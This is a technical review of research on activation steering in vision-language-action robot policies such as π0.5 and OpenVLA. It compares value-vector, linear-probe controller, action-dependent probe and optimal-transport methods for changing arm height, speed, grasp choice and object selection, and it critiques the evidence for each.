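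The score for each rollout was the hand's closest distance to the yellow chips minus its closest distance to the red ones, so a positive score meant the hand had come closer to red. Neither set of vectors consistently moved the robot towards its colour. Their scores varied a lot and overlapped those for the random vectors. Naming the colour in the prompt had a clearer effect.

With ten rollouts per condition, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.3 standard deviations or more. The experiment could have missed a modest pull towards red, but it would probably have detected a consistent one.

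### Model, concept or method

The two hardware tests used the same number of vectors, the same strength and the same kind of control, but differed in almost everything else.

| | Häon and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | UR5 | Mobile ALOHA, one arm |
| Model | π0-FAST, which outputs action tokens | π0.5, with a flow-matching action expert |
| What the steering should change | Height or speed of the motion | Which colour the robot approaches |
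| Fine-tuning instructions | No mention of height or speed | Named the colour |
| Outcome | "Low" and "slow" had an effect, "high" and "fast" had none | Neither colour had a consistent effect |

The difference in model may be part of the explanation. In π0-FAST, the network that receives the edit also produces the action tokens, whereas in π0.5, an edit to the backbone affects the motion only through what the action expert reads from it. Jin and colleagues have separate evidence that this path is weak. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions, and switched off single directions in the backbone. Average task success fell by less than 3 percentage points, while doing the same to the most active directions in the action expert brought it close to zero. But switching off 16 random directions at the backbone's first layer cut success on one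 group of tasks from 98% to 8%, so the backbone does affect behavior. The model also can't be the whole explanation, because when Buurmeijer and colleagues used value vectors as a baseline on π0.5, the robot's choice of a glass bowl over a plastic one rose from 48% to 94%, though its use of the preferred grasp on a bottle fell from 28% to 3%.

Height and speed describe the motion itself, so an edit can lower or shrink every movement without reference to the scene. Approaching the red chips, however, requires the network to connect "red" with a place in the image. An edit that pushes every token towards "red" also pushes the patches showing yellow chips, so it carries no information about where to go.

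*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) provides some indirect support for this explanation. Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instructions for 10,000 recorded moments from LIBERO and measured how the predictions of π0.5 and another robot model, GR00T N1.7, changed. Both models' predictions changed a lot when "left" became "right", but comparatively little when the instruction named an object that wasn't there. However, Jin and colleagues' robot did respond to colour words in its prompt. The glass bowl also fits this explanation poorly, because choosing a bowl means picking out an object too.

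The two studies' results differ less than they first appear to. On the UR5, two of the four clusters had no visible effect and a third changed only predictions, so two failures out of two on Mobile ALOHA are not very surprising. In both studies, researchers chose vectors for the words they promoted, without first checking how they affected the robot.

Steering height in π0.5 on Mobile ALOHA and colour in π0-FAST on the UR5 would separate these explanations, but neither group ran that experiment. On the present evidence, the method looks like the main weakness, and the concept probably made things worse in the colour test. The bowl result shows that a word-based direction can sometimes work very well, but there seems to be no way to tell in advance which directions will.

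### Why a word label can outlive its meaning

In a language model, a value vector that promotes "slow" makes the word "slow" more likely, so the label describes the vector's effect. OpenVLA and π0-FAST never need to output the word "slow". Their robot training rewards only correct action tokens, so it does nothing to preserve a connection between the "slow" vector and slow movement. It also does little to remove the vector's "slow" label.

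Häon and colleagues found that the labels survive. They sampled ten value vectors from each layer of π0 and of PaliGemma, the vision-language model it was built on, and found recognisable patterns among the vectors' top 30 tokens about equally often in both. When they compared π0-FAST before and after fine-tuning on DROID, the tokens whose frequency changed most were almost all action tokens. They take the surviving words as a sign that the robot model still reasons with these concepts. But the words would look the same if they were leftovers that the model no longer used. Only steering can distinguish these two possibilities, and the steering results are mixed.

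The projection also assumes that a vector acts through the output matrix. This is at least partly true for π0-FAST, where the same matrix scores both words and action tokens, but it allows another explanation of the "slow" result. One of the six "slow" vectors has four action tokens among its ten strongest tokens, so setting its neuron to 10 may promote those four motor commands directly, whether or not the network uses a concept of slowness. The random vectors don't rule this out, because they would promote different commands. Repeating the test without that vector would help check this explanation.

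The assumption does not hold for motion in π0.5. The action expert reads the backbone's *keys* and *values*, which separate matrices compute from the activations at each layer. Suppose a vector is (1, 0), the output matrix scores "red" by the first number, and the key and value matrices use only the second. The projection would label this a strong "red" vector, but the action expert would receive nothing from it. The depth of the edit also matters. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* found that the neurons selected by this kind of projection in OpenVLA were mostly in the second half of the network. If the same is true of π0.5, most of the edit would come too late to change what the action expert reads from the earlier layers.

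Jin and colleagues conclude that reading directions through the vocabulary does not transfer to robot policies, because actions belong to a control space and not to the language vocabulary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* argues more generally that tools built for language models still return plausible numbers on robot models after their assumptions have failed. In this case, projecting a vector onto the vocabulary produces a list of words whether or not they relate to the robot's motion.

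A label can match a vector's top tokens without capturing what the vector encodes. One of the "up" vectors in OpenVLA has "coming" and "forth" among its top five tokens, which suggests the "up" of "coming up" more than a direction in space. In π0-FAST, one of the "low" vectors promotes "low" and "high" almost alternately, and one of the "high" vectors also promotes "low". Such vectors may encode the subject of height without encoding a direction, which could partly explain why the "high" cluster failed to raise the arm. Häon and colleagues acknowledge that a cluster can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector that means "up" in one model or task may behave differently in another.

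## Setting a feature to a target range

Häon and colleagues choose steering directions by the words those directions promote, then test their effect on the robot. Buurmeijer and colleagues instead start from labelled examples of robot behaviour. They train a linear probe to estimate a feature from the activations, then change the activations just enough to bring the estimate into a chosen range. Their experiments are the best evidence so far that linear edits are enough to steer a robot policy.

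The method comes from work on language models, where Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, used it to control the toxicity, sentiment and language of generated text. They reserve "steering" for edits that push activations in a helpful direction without any guarantee, and use "control" for edits that provably bring activations into a specified region. Their proof covers only activations, and extending it to the generated text requires assumptions they call rigid.

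### The observer and the smallest edit

Buurmeijer and colleagues call their probe an *observer*. It estimates a feature's value as W · x + b, where x is the average of a layer's activations over all tokens. They fit a separate W and b for each feature and each layer, using examples labeled with the feature's value.

The user then chooses a range for the feature, from min to max. The *controller* adds the shortest vector u that brings the reading into this range, and there is an exact formula for it:

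- If the reading is already in the range, u = 0.
- If the reading is above max, u = (max − reading) · W / ‖W‖².
- If the reading is below min, u = (min − reading) · W / ‖W‖².

The edit therefore always points along W or directly against it, and its size depends on the current activation.

In a toy example, the activation is x = (0.05, 0.3, 0.04), and the observer for lift height in metres has W = (2, 0, 1) and b = 0. The upper limit is 0.10.

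- The reading is 2 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.04 = 0.14, which is 0.04 too high.
- ‖W‖² is 4 + 0 + 1 = 5.
- The edit is u = (0.10 − 0.14) / 5 · (2, 0, 1) = (−0.016, 0, −0.008).
- The new activation is (0.034, 0.3, 0.032), and its reading is 0.068 + 0.032 = 0.10.

Other edits also bring the reading to 0.10. Lowering only the first number by 0.02 would work, but that edit has length 0.02, compared with 0.018 for u. Any part of an edit perpendicular to W adds length without changing the reading, so the shortest edit is parallel to W.

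The main difference from adding a fixed vector is that the controller varies the size of the shift. Suppose three activations give readings of 0.08, 0.12 and 0.20, again with a limit of 0.10. A fixed shift that lowers every reading by 0.04 gives 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16. The average is now below the limit, but the third reading is still far too high, and the first was lowered even though it was already within the limit. The controller leaves the first at 0.08 and lowers the other two to 0.10. Buurmeijer and colleagues show the same problem in real activations from layer 9 of π0.5, where a fixed shift left individual readings outside the range.

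For yes-or-no features, such as whether the robot will take a mug by its handle, the observer's reading corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−reading)). A probability of at least 90% therefore requires a reading of at least ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2, and the same formula applies with 2.2 as the minimum.

### Why every token gets the same shift

The observer takes only the average over tokens as input, so many different changes to the individual tokens can produce the shift u. With two tokens, the controller could lower an average by 0.016 by subtracting 0.016 from both tokens or 0.032 from one of them. The sum of the squared changes is about 0.0005 in the first case and 0.001 in the second. With N tokens, an even split always gives the smallest sum, and putting the whole change into one token makes it N times as large.

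This is the smallest edit by that measure, but it may not disturb the robot least. The action expert reads individual tokens, not their average. Two scenes can have different tokens but the same average (1 and 3 in one, 2 and 2 in the other), so the controller would give both the same edit. Buurmeijer and colleagues acknowledge that the averages are summaries and may not determine the action.

The controller can act at one layer or several. It measures the feature again at each layer, and this measurement includes the effect of earlier edits, so later edits may be smaller or zero. The controller adds about 1% to the model's running time.

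### What a linear probe can read

Before steering, Buurmeijer and colleagues checked how much about the robot a linear observer can recover. They tested π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 on LIBERO and DROID, and OpenVLA on BridgeData V2. For each quantity, they trained an observer at each layer, scored it on a held-out tenth of the data, and reported the best layer.

The scores for continuous quantities are R² values, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average.

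| Quantity | How well the observers read it |
|---|---|
| Position of the hand | R² from 0.81 to 1.00 |
| Orientation of the hand | R² from 0.53 to 0.99 |
| Commanded movement and rotation | Well below position and orientation, and about a third lower on DROID than on LIBERO |
| Gripper open or closed | Close to perfect |
| Command to the gripper | Varies more between models and datasets |

The position scores are less impressive than they look, because some of these models receive the robot's joint readings, which determine the position of the hand. OpenVLA gets only a single camera image, so it has to infer the position from that. All the scores are probably slightly inflated, since Buurmeijer and colleagues seem to have picked the best layer using the same data they report scores on. They also don't state whether the held-out tenth of the data consisted of whole recordings. If it consisted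 of single moments, many of them would have had near-identical neighbours in the training data.

For steering, the commands matter more than the current position, but the observers estimate the commands least accurately. One explanation Buurmeijer and colleagues offer is that the LIBERO demonstrations are fairly rigid, so the robot's state nearly determines its next action. In real-robot data such as DROID, human operators do different things in similar situations. If half of them go 1 cm left around an obstacle and half go 1 cm right, the best prediction is zero movement and R² is 0, however the network represents its plans. So a low score on DROID doesn't prove that the network lacks a linear representation of its actions.

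### How the motion responds

A readable feature might still not affect the output. To test this, Buurmeijer and colleagues added αW to the activations of π0 and π0-FAST, one layer at a time, and measured the average change in the corresponding part of the action over 50 LIBERO episodes.

Larger values of α generally produced larger changes in all six numbers that describe the hand's movement and rotation. This held for both models, although one generates its actions by flow matching and the other as tokens. π0.5 responded similarly. The gripper command also tended to follow α, but less regularly.

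A smooth average can hide abrupt changes, though. If an edit has no effect on 70% of predictions and adds 10 mm of upward movement to the other 30%, the average change is 3 mm. This could easily happen in π0-FAST, where a small edit may or may not switch a token. It is almost certain to happen with the gripper, which can only open or close.

For this test, Buurmeijer and colleagues report the change only in the quantity they were steering, so an edit meant to raise the arm might also have moved it sideways. They also don't compare W with random vectors of the same length, although random vectors would be unlikely to produce an ordered response in the right quantity six times out of six.

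### Closed-loop results with π0.5

In the more demanding tests, Buurmeijer and colleagues ran π0.5 with steering, both in LIBERO and on DROID hardware. They compared their controller with the unmodified policy and with the value vectors of Häon and colleagues.

In the first test, the robot had to lift an object either no more than 10 cm or at least 20 cm while carrying it. Each method had 100 rollouts, ten for each of the ten tasks in the LIBERO suite that varies the layout. π0.5 rarely meets either limit by itself. Even when it sampled up to 100 action chunks at each re-plan and executed one that met the limit if there was one, fewer than 10% of rollouts satisfied the limit.

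With the controller, the robot met both limits far more often, and task success stayed high. With value vectors, it met the upper limit in about 74% of rollouts and the lower limit in none, an asymmetry Häon and colleagues also saw on their own arm. The controller's success with both limits is the clearest advantage of fitting a direction to measured heights instead of words. However, Buurmeijer and colleagues don't report how many rollouts both met the limit and finished the task.

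The other four tests were about how the robot grasps an object and which object it takes.

| Task | Preferred outcome | Unmodified π0.5 | Value vectors | Controller | Rollouts per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a wine bottle (simulation) | Grasp at the base, not the top | 28% | 3% | 73% | 100 |
| Pick up a full coffee mug (hardware) | Grasp by the handle, not the rim | 14% | 38% | 74% | 50 |
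| Choose an object for a blender (hardware) | Banana, not metal fork | 52% | 64% | 100% | 50 |
| Choose a bowl for an oven (hardware) | Glass, not plastic | 48% | 94% | 100% | 50 |

The improvements over the unmodified policy are much too large to be due to chance. The gain is 45 percentage points for the wine bottle, with a 95% margin of error of about 12 points, and 60 points for the mug, with a margin of 16. The comparison with value vectors is closer for the bowls, where the controller produced the correct choice in all 50 rollouts and value vectors did so in 47. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

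Task success is not very informative in the two object tests because it only requires the robot to handle the chosen object, which it did with every method. For the mug, success means grasping it, so it doesn't show whether the robot could then carry the coffee without spilling it.

It is also unclear whether the object tests steered the arm toward an object or toward a position. Buurmeijer and colleagues don't state whether the banana and the fork swapped places between rollouts. If the banana was always on the left, an edit that only sent the arm left would have scored 100%. Jin and colleagues did balance the positions of their red and yellow chips, and their steering by colour failed. This may partly explain why the same kind of value vectors did so well with the bowls and so badly with the chips. A test with the objects' positions swapped would easily settle the question.

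### What the guarantee covers

The controller is designed to always bring the observer's reading into the target range. The robot still grasped the bottle by the top in 27% of rollouts and the mug by the rim in 26%. Assuming that the edit was active as the robot reached for the object, the reading was in the target range during these wrong grasps. Buurmeijer and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee safety, and suggest combining it with filters that check the robot's commands.

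In the toy example, the observer's reading can meet the limit while the arm exceeds it. Suppose the later layers ignore the first number of the activation and compute the lift height as 3.5 times the third. Before the edit, this gives 3.5 × 0.04 = 0.14, which matches the observer's reading. After the edit, the reading is exactly 0.10, but the lift height is 3.5 × 0.032 = 0.112, so the arm rises to 11.2 cm and breaks the limit. Two thirds of the change in the reading's inputs went into the first number, which doesn't affect the motion.

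*ObserverBench* (2026) explains that a controller needs both an estimate of how far the model is from the target and a direction to push in, and that the estimate can be right while the direction is unhelpful. Buurmeijer and colleagues use a single vector W for both and tested the two only together. Keeping W for the estimate and replacing only the direction, for example with a difference of means, would show how much each contributes. Other groups have found the direction to be the weak part. Jeong and colleagues report that a fixed probe direction often moves a quantity the wrong way, and Khayatan and colleagues got inconsistent results when they applied a version of this edit to π0.5 and SmolVLA.

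The observers also need a new set of labels for each feature. Heights and speeds can come from the robot's logs, but for a grasp, someone has to look at each rollout and record whether the robot took the handle or the rim.

Buurmeijer and colleagues took those labels from the 50 rollouts of the unmodified policy, the same policy that the controller then steered. Reusing these rollouts avoided running new ones, but it limited what the observers could learn. In the mug task, the unmodified policy took the handle in 14% of 50 rollouts, so the observer had only seven successful examples to learn from. Each example supplied many activations, but they all came from the same seven grasps. If a policy never takes the handle, the method has no successful examples to learn from unless someone records them in another way.

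An observer fitted on unsteered rollouts may also be wrong about steered ones. When the edit changes where the arm goes, the camera images and activations change too, and they may no longer resemble the examples used to fit W. *ObserverBench* points out that an observer only needs to be accurate on the states that the edits can reach. One could check this here by labelling some steered rollouts and measuring the observer's error on them.

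### Two versions, and the question of the pause

Buurmeijer and colleagues released the paper in March 2026 and later revised it, and the two versions differ on how much a model's architecture matters. In an earlier abstract, published by the machine learning conference ICML, they report that linear observers read action features poorly in OpenVLA and accurately in π0.5, and they attribute the difference to architecture.

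The revision drops that claim. It adds π0 and π0-FAST, closely related models that generate actions differently, and tests both on the same data. Linear observers could read actions from both, and the difference between simulated and real data was larger than any difference between architectures. OpenVLA was the only model in the revision tested on BridgeData V2, and it had no joint readings, so a low score for OpenVLA could come from the data or the missing joint readings. The later conclusion is better supported, so the poor readability of actions in OpenVLA isn't a good reason to expect linear steering to fail in token-based models generally.

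The versions also matter for a criticism by Khayatan and colleagues, who wrote in July 2026 that the method has to pause its edit to preserve task success and that their own method does not. If they are right, the high success rates partly reflect periods when steering was paused.

The revision applies the lift limits only while the robot is carrying the object, though it doesn't explicitly describe a pause. Some such restriction is unavoidable, because an arm that has to stay 20 cm up can't take anything off a table. But if the edit was off the rest of the time, the robot grasped and placed the object unsteered, which is when a small error is most likely to ruin the task. The revision doesn't specify when the edit was on for the grasp and object tests.

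The criticism seems fair as a description of the lift test, but the revision doesn't show that the pause was necessary, because Buurmeijer and colleagues don't report a comparison with an edit that stays on for the whole rollout. Khayatan and colleagues' results suggest that timing matters for height. When they steered π0.5 towards less vertical movement throughout the task, the arm sometimes stayed too low to get the object into a basket, and task success fell. They list learning when to intervene as a next step for their method.

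## Why a readable feature may not be controllable

Suppose a layer holds only two numbers, and in every recording both equal the height, in centimeters, that the arm is about to move to. A probe fitted to these recordings happens to use the first number. The action head, the part of the network that outputs the motion, uses the second. If the activation is (12, 12), the probe reads 12 and the arm moves to 12 cm. Adding 5 along the probe's direction, (1, 0), changes the activation to (17, 12). The probe now reads 17, but the arm still moves to 12 cm.

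More recordings wouldn't reveal the problem, because the two numbers agree in all of them. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the data equally well. With a little noise, the fit gives more weight to the less noisy number, whether or not the action head uses it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 mm in the first number and 3 mm in the second, the best weights are 0.9 and 0.1. An edit along those weights that raises the reading by 10 cm raises the second number, and therefore the arm, by only 1.2 cm.

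A difference of means works better in this example. If the high examples average (20, 20) and the low ones average (10, 10), the difference is (10, 10). Adding it changes both numbers, so the arm moves. The difference captures everything that varies with height, including the part the action head uses.

### How much of a probe's direction matters

In language models too, a direction that separates activations well may work poorly for steering. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) tried to stop a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from calling tools. A linear probe perfectly separated the two relevant kinds of activation, but steering along the probe's direction left average tool use at 1.235. Steering along the difference between the two kinds' means left it at 0.235, and steering along a probe trained on shuffled labels left it at 1.755.

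Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain such gaps by splitting the effect of a small edit into three factors that multiply:

- capacity, which is how much a step in that direction changes the model's output at all;
- responsiveness, which is how much room the wanted words have to gain probability in the current context;
- alignment, which is whether the change favors the wanted words over others.

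Shafran and Geva measured these factors for 50 concepts in four language models. Low capacity cut an edit's effect by 84%, and low responsiveness cut it by 95%. With low alignment, the edit could suppress the concept it was meant to promote. Only about 1% of the directions in a layer had much capacity, and probes often pointed partly outside them. When each probe was restricted to the high-capacity directions, steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while the probes' accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

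They also found that the best direction for a concept depends on the context, which is harder to fix. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A direction that was best in one context had at most 40% of the best possible alignment in another.

Steering along a probe's direction can also fail for reasons that the two-number example leaves out. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied medical errors made by language models. Erasing the probe's direction lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, so the model used it, yet adding a fixed vector along it didn't correct the errors. Conversely, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found vectors that steered language models with over 90% accuracy, although projecting them onto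 the vocabulary gave incoherent words.

For robots, the clearest case of a readable quantity that steering failed to control is task progress in π0.5. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a probe that predicted the remaining share of a task with an R² of 0.95, but moving the activation along the probe's direction had no useful effect. One reason may be that the probe relied on the images. When they changed the target object in the instruction, progress towards the new target should have been close to zero, but the probe's output barely changed. Progress was also partly readable in the vision-language model that π0.5 was built from, before any robot training. A camera image of a half-finished task shows that it is half finished, whether or not the policy uses that fact to choose its actions. Bhardwaj and colleagues call their negative result narrow because they tried only one direction, at one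 layer and one strength.

### The value after the action

A concept such as "French" stays the same while a language model writes a word, but the height of a mug changes as a robot acts, and where the mug will be afterwards is what matters for control. Jeong and colleagues based their September 2026 version of the linear representation hypothesis for vision-language-action models on this difference.

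Let x be the physical state, h(x) the activation, u a chunk of actions, and x′ the state that results from executing u in x. Let q be the quantity of interest, such as the mug's height. The hypothesis has two parts.

**Linear probing:** there is a function w that gives a list of weights for each chunk, such that for every state and every chunk

q(x′) = h(x) · w(u)

**Linear steering** is possible at a state x if there is a nonzero vector v(x) such that, when the policy receives h(x) + αv(x) instead of h(x), the expected value of q(x′) never falls as α grows.

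The weights depend on the actions, unlike those of an ordinary probe. Suppose h(x) contains the mug's current height and a 1 if the gripper is holding the mug, or a 0 if it isn't. For a chunk that moves the hand up 3 cm, the weights are (1, 3). With the mug at 10 cm and in the gripper, the prediction is (10, 1) · (1, 3) = 13 cm. With the gripper empty, it is (10, 0) · (1, 3) = 10 cm. The same chunk has different effects in the two states, so no single direction can be right for both. A static probe, which reads only the current height, would have the weights (1, 0) and predict 10 cm in both cases.

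Even a vector that does nothing meets the definition of steering, because "never falls" includes staying constant. The size of the effect has to be measured in experiments.

A language model's output matrix holds one vector for each word, and these vectors are natural directions to measure along. A robot policy has no such matrix for outcomes like the height of a mug after a movement. Jeong and colleagues instead use the *signature* of the action chunk, a list of integrals that summarize it. The simplest entries are the totals of each input over the chunk. The next ones record order, such as how much turning came before how much driving. Order matters because a cart ends up to one side if it turns before driving, but not if it drives first.

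Jeong and colleagues prove that, for any list of quantities and any desired accuracy, some activation of finite length allows linear probes for all of them. The proof requires smooth dynamics, bounded inputs and a short enough time span. A gripper closing on a mug is abrupt, so it fits the smoothness condition poorly. The theorem shows only that such a representation can exist, and the paper notes that a trained network need not contain it.

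### When steering must work

Their second theorem states when moving along the probe's direction is certain to move the quantity the right way, or at least not the wrong way. It has two assumptions. The probe must be exact at the current state. And the policy must choose chunks at random from a particular family of distributions, in which the activation enters the same way it enters the last layer of a language model:

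probability of u ∝ base(u) · exp(h · S(u))

Here S(u) is the signature of chunk u, and base(u) is a fixed preference among chunks. Treating an activation as the parameter of a distribution over outputs comes from *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), where the outputs are words.

Under these assumptions, steering with strength α multiplies the probability of each chunk by exp(α · q(x′)), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This shifts probability toward chunks that lead to higher values of q. The expected value of q changes with α at a rate equal to the variance of q among the chunks the policy might choose. Because a variance can't be negative, the expected value can't fall as α increases.

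For example, suppose a policy is equally likely to pick a chunk that leaves a mug on the table or one that lifts it 10 cm. With α = 0.1 per centimeter, steering multiplies the lifting chunk's weight by e¹ ≈ 2.7, which raises its probability from 50% to 73% and the expected height from 5 to 7.3 cm. If the lifting chunk had started at 1%, the same edit would raise its probability only to 2.7% and the expected height from 0.1 to 0.27 cm. So in this theory, steering has a large effect when several outcomes are likely and hardly any when one is nearly certain. It also can't produce an outcome that no available chunk leads to.

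Jeong and colleagues checked the arithmetic on a simulated vehicle that drives towards a goal one unit ahead. The vehicle chooses among 671 maneuvers, each a turn followed by a turn back, and q is its final sideways position. They built the activation and the policy by hand so that both assumptions hold exactly. With α at 0, 4 and 8, the expected value of q was 0.000, 0.134 and 0.255. The measured slope of expected q against α matched the variance of q to about ten decimal places. For large α, expected q leveled off at 0.688 because the policy put nearly all its probability on the most extreme maneuvers, which left almost no variance in q.

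This confirms the derivation but provides no evidence about trained robots. The policies in use weren't designed to belong to this family, and there is no reason to expect an activation in a trained network to be the parameter that the theorem requires.

### Steering through the action head

For their test on a trained model, Jeong and colleagues used OpenVLA-OFT and one LIBERO task, in which the robot puts a white mug on the left plate and a yellow-and-white mug on the right. OpenVLA-OFT always outputs the same chunk for the same input, so its choices have no variance and, as the researchers acknowledge, the theorem doesn't apply. They could still test whether a probe supplies a useful direction.

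They saved 788 moments from runs of the task. From each of 404 of these moments, they ran 32 different chunks of eight actions, resetting the simulator before each chunk, and recorded where the mugs ended up. The probes read the last layer's activations, which a small network called the action head then turns into motion.

Static probes read the current heights of the mugs well, with R² values of 0.96 and 0.97, but the same readings predicted the heights after an action chunk with R² values of only 0.64 and 0.62. Adding a term that depended on the chunk raised these values to 0.95 and 0.96, and replacing the linear functions with small neural networks barely improved them. The activations therefore contain linearly readable information about what an action will do.

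To steer, Jeong and colleagues followed the path from the activation to the physical result:

activation → action head → actions → height after the chunk

The probe covers the last arrow, the change in height for a small change in the actions. The action head covers the first two. Since it is available, the researchers could nudge the activation slightly in each direction and see how the actions changed. Multiplying the two sets of slopes gives the direction in which the predicted height rises fastest. In the two-number example at the start, the action head responds only to the second number, so the result is (0, 1), the direction the probe missed.

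They compared this direction with four others, all scaled to the same length. The "bare probe" is the action-dependent probe used without the action head. They found the simulator's own gradient by trying small edits and executing the results, and used it as the best available answer. The table gives the median change, in millimeters, between the strongest negative and the strongest positive edit.

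| Quantity | Simulator gradient | Through the action head | Bare probe | Static probe | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the arm | +9.5 | +9.8 | +0.4 | −4.2 | +0.6 |
| Height of the white mug | +12.9 | +12.9 | +2.1 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| White mug's closeness to its plate | +12.3 | +11.9 | +7.6 | −11.3 | −1.8 |
| Other mug's closeness to its plate | +12.4 | +12.2 | +9.2 | +3.5 | −0.2 |

The direction through the action head matched the simulator's gradient for all seven quantities tested, including three not shown here. The quantity rose steadily with α at 138 of 140 states. At the other two, the probe was inaccurate for the actions the edit produced.

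The bare probe did no better than a random vector for arm height but recovered about three quarters of the effect for the second mug's distance to its plate. Jeong and colleagues don't know why the probe's performance varies so much. The static probe, the kind most researchers use, moved the arm the wrong way. The team suggests that the policy may compensate for what it perceives, but didn't test this. For example, if the policy's target height is 20 cm and it perceives the arm at 12 cm, it will raise the arm by 8 cm. If an edit increases the perceived height to 15 cm, the policy will raise the arm by only 5 cm, and the arm will end up lower than it would have without the edit.

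These results are strong for the case they cover, but that case favors steering. Jeong and colleagues picked the states where the choice of chunk most affected the quantity. They also edited an activation only one small network away from the motion, where choosing an activation is close to choosing the actions themselves. Their success is therefore little evidence about steering in the 30 or so earlier layers. And although computing the direction requires no simulator, training the probe required executing nearly 13,000 chunks from restored states. This data couldn't be collected the same way on a physical robot, because nobody can return a half-lifted mug to exactly the same position 32 times.

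Jeong and colleagues also recomputed the steering vector at every re-plan during closed-loop execution, six times over 2.4 seconds. When they steered the hand towards or away from the white mug, its final distance from that mug was 9 cm with positive steering, 11.8 cm without steering and 20 cm with negative steering. When they steered it towards or away from the other mug, its final distances from that mug were 24.1, 26.9 and 29.8 cm, in the same order. The robot headed for the white mug in every case, and steering towards the other mug bent its path by only a few centimeters. They show this for a single episode and give no task success rates.

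### Matching distributions in the action expert

OpenVLA-OFT does not use flow matching, so its results may not apply to models that do, such as π0.5. Khayatan and colleagues studied flow-matching models in July 2026 and concluded that speed and similar features are linearly decodable in the action expert but not linearly steerable. They designed DiMaS (distribution matching for steering) to replace the linear edit.

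To slow a robot down, they collect activations from the expert and label each with the speed of the action it produced. The fastest quarter forms the source group and the slowest quarter the target group. They then compute an *optimal transport* map, which pairs source activations with target activations in the way that minimizes the total squared distance within pairs.

Suppose each activation is a single number, the fast examples are 1, 2 and 3, and the slow ones are 10, 10 and 19. The means are 2 and 13, so steering by the difference of means adds 11 to each fast example and gives 12, 13 and 14. These have the right mean, but none of them matches an actual slow activation. Optimal transport pairs 1 with 10, 2 with 10 and 3 with 19, so each result is a value that occurs when the robot moves slowly.

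While the robot runs, the edit has four steps:

1. A linear classifier, called the gate, checks whether the activation already belongs with the slow group. If so, nothing changes.
2. Otherwise, DiMaS finds the most similar activation in the recorded fast group.
3. It looks up that activation's partner in the slow group.
4. It moves the current activation part of the way there, by a share α between 0 and 1.

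If the current value is 2.2, the nearest fast example is 2 and its partner is 10. With α = 0.5, the new value is 6.1, halfway between 2.2 and 10.

Moving the activation all the way to its partner controlled the speed but often made the task fail, so it had to be moved only halfway. A plausible reason, which Khayatan and colleagues don't test, is that the partner comes from another moment in another rollout, so it also carries information about where the hand and the objects were then. Keeping half of the original activation would give the policy some information about the present scene.

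They apply the edit at the second-to-last layer of the expert, at every denoising step. Computing the maps for one LIBERO suite takes about 85 minutes, and using them adds at most about 6 ms to each prediction.

### What DiMaS changed and what the linear edits did not

Khayatan and colleagues tested DiMaS on π0.5 and SmolVLA in LIBERO by trying to raise and lower two features, the hand's average speed and its vertical displacement (the total distance it travels up and down during a rollout).

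DiMaS changed speed in both directions on both models and mostly preserved task success, though slowing the robot on the long tasks of LIBERO-10 reduced success from 96% to 90%. It also changed vertical displacement in both directions on π0.5, but success dropped more. On SmolVLA, it controlled vertical displacement less reliably. Lowering a feature generally worked better than raising it. Khayatan and colleagues think this is because successful robots already slow down and descend to grasp and place things, so lowering these features strengthens something the policy already does.

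The comparison methods did much worse. Khayatan and colleagues tried a difference of means in the backbone, a probe-based shift in either the backbone or the action expert, and an added sentence such as "Do this slowly." Often the feature didn't change. In other cases, the edit meant to raise it and the edit meant to lower it both moved it in the same direction.

They base their explanation on SmolVLA's activations. In the action expert, a linear classifier separated fast from slow activations with over 93% accuracy in the deeper layers even at the first denoising step, and with nearly 100% in the later steps. In the backbone, its accuracy never exceeded 87%. This favors intervening in the expert, although the comparison is slightly biased against the backbone, which runs before the random noise is drawn and so can't contain any part of the speed that depends on that noise.

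Khayatan and colleagues then shifted the fast activations along the classifier's direction and plotted the result in two dimensions. The fast and slow groups had different shapes. A small shift barely moved the fast group, and a large one moved it without making it look like the slow group. A fixed shift moves every point by the same amount, so it can't change a group's shape, and they think this is why linear steering fails.

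The geometry is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. To slow a robot down, an edit only has to change the part of the activation that sets the speed. The rest should probably stay as it was, because some of the difference in shape comes from the scenes in which robots move fast or slowly. In the two-number example, an edit along the second number controls the arm perfectly without making the low group look like the high one.

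The experiments also cover fewer kinds of edit than the phrase "not linearly steerable" implies. Khayatan and colleagues tested only linear edits that add a vector, not ones that multiply by a matrix, which can stretch and rotate a group of activations as well as move it. In the action expert, where DiMaS works, the only linear edit they report is the probe-based one. They tested the difference of means only in the backbone. Probes tend to give poor steering directions in language models and gave very poor ones in OpenVLA-OFT, so the failure in the expert may be due more to the probe's direction than to linear edits in general. This is an inference, and testing a difference of means in the expert could easily prove it wrong.

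The choice of layer may matter as much as the kind of edit. When Khayatan and colleagues applied DiMaS's optimal transport map at layers 3 to 9 of π0.5, the edit meant to slow the robot made it faster, the same way the linear baselines failed. Only the late layers, from about 15 to 17, gave a clean effect in the intended direction.

### Two results for the same model

Khayatan and colleagues report failures with linear edits, while Buurmeijer and colleagues successfully steered π0.5 with probes in the backbone. The two conclusions don't strictly contradict each other, because Khayatan and colleagues' conclusion is about the action expert, which Buurmeijer and colleagues never edited. But Khayatan and colleagues also applied a version of the probe-based method to the backbone of π0.5, and it worked poorly there. The site of the edit therefore explains only part of the disagreement.

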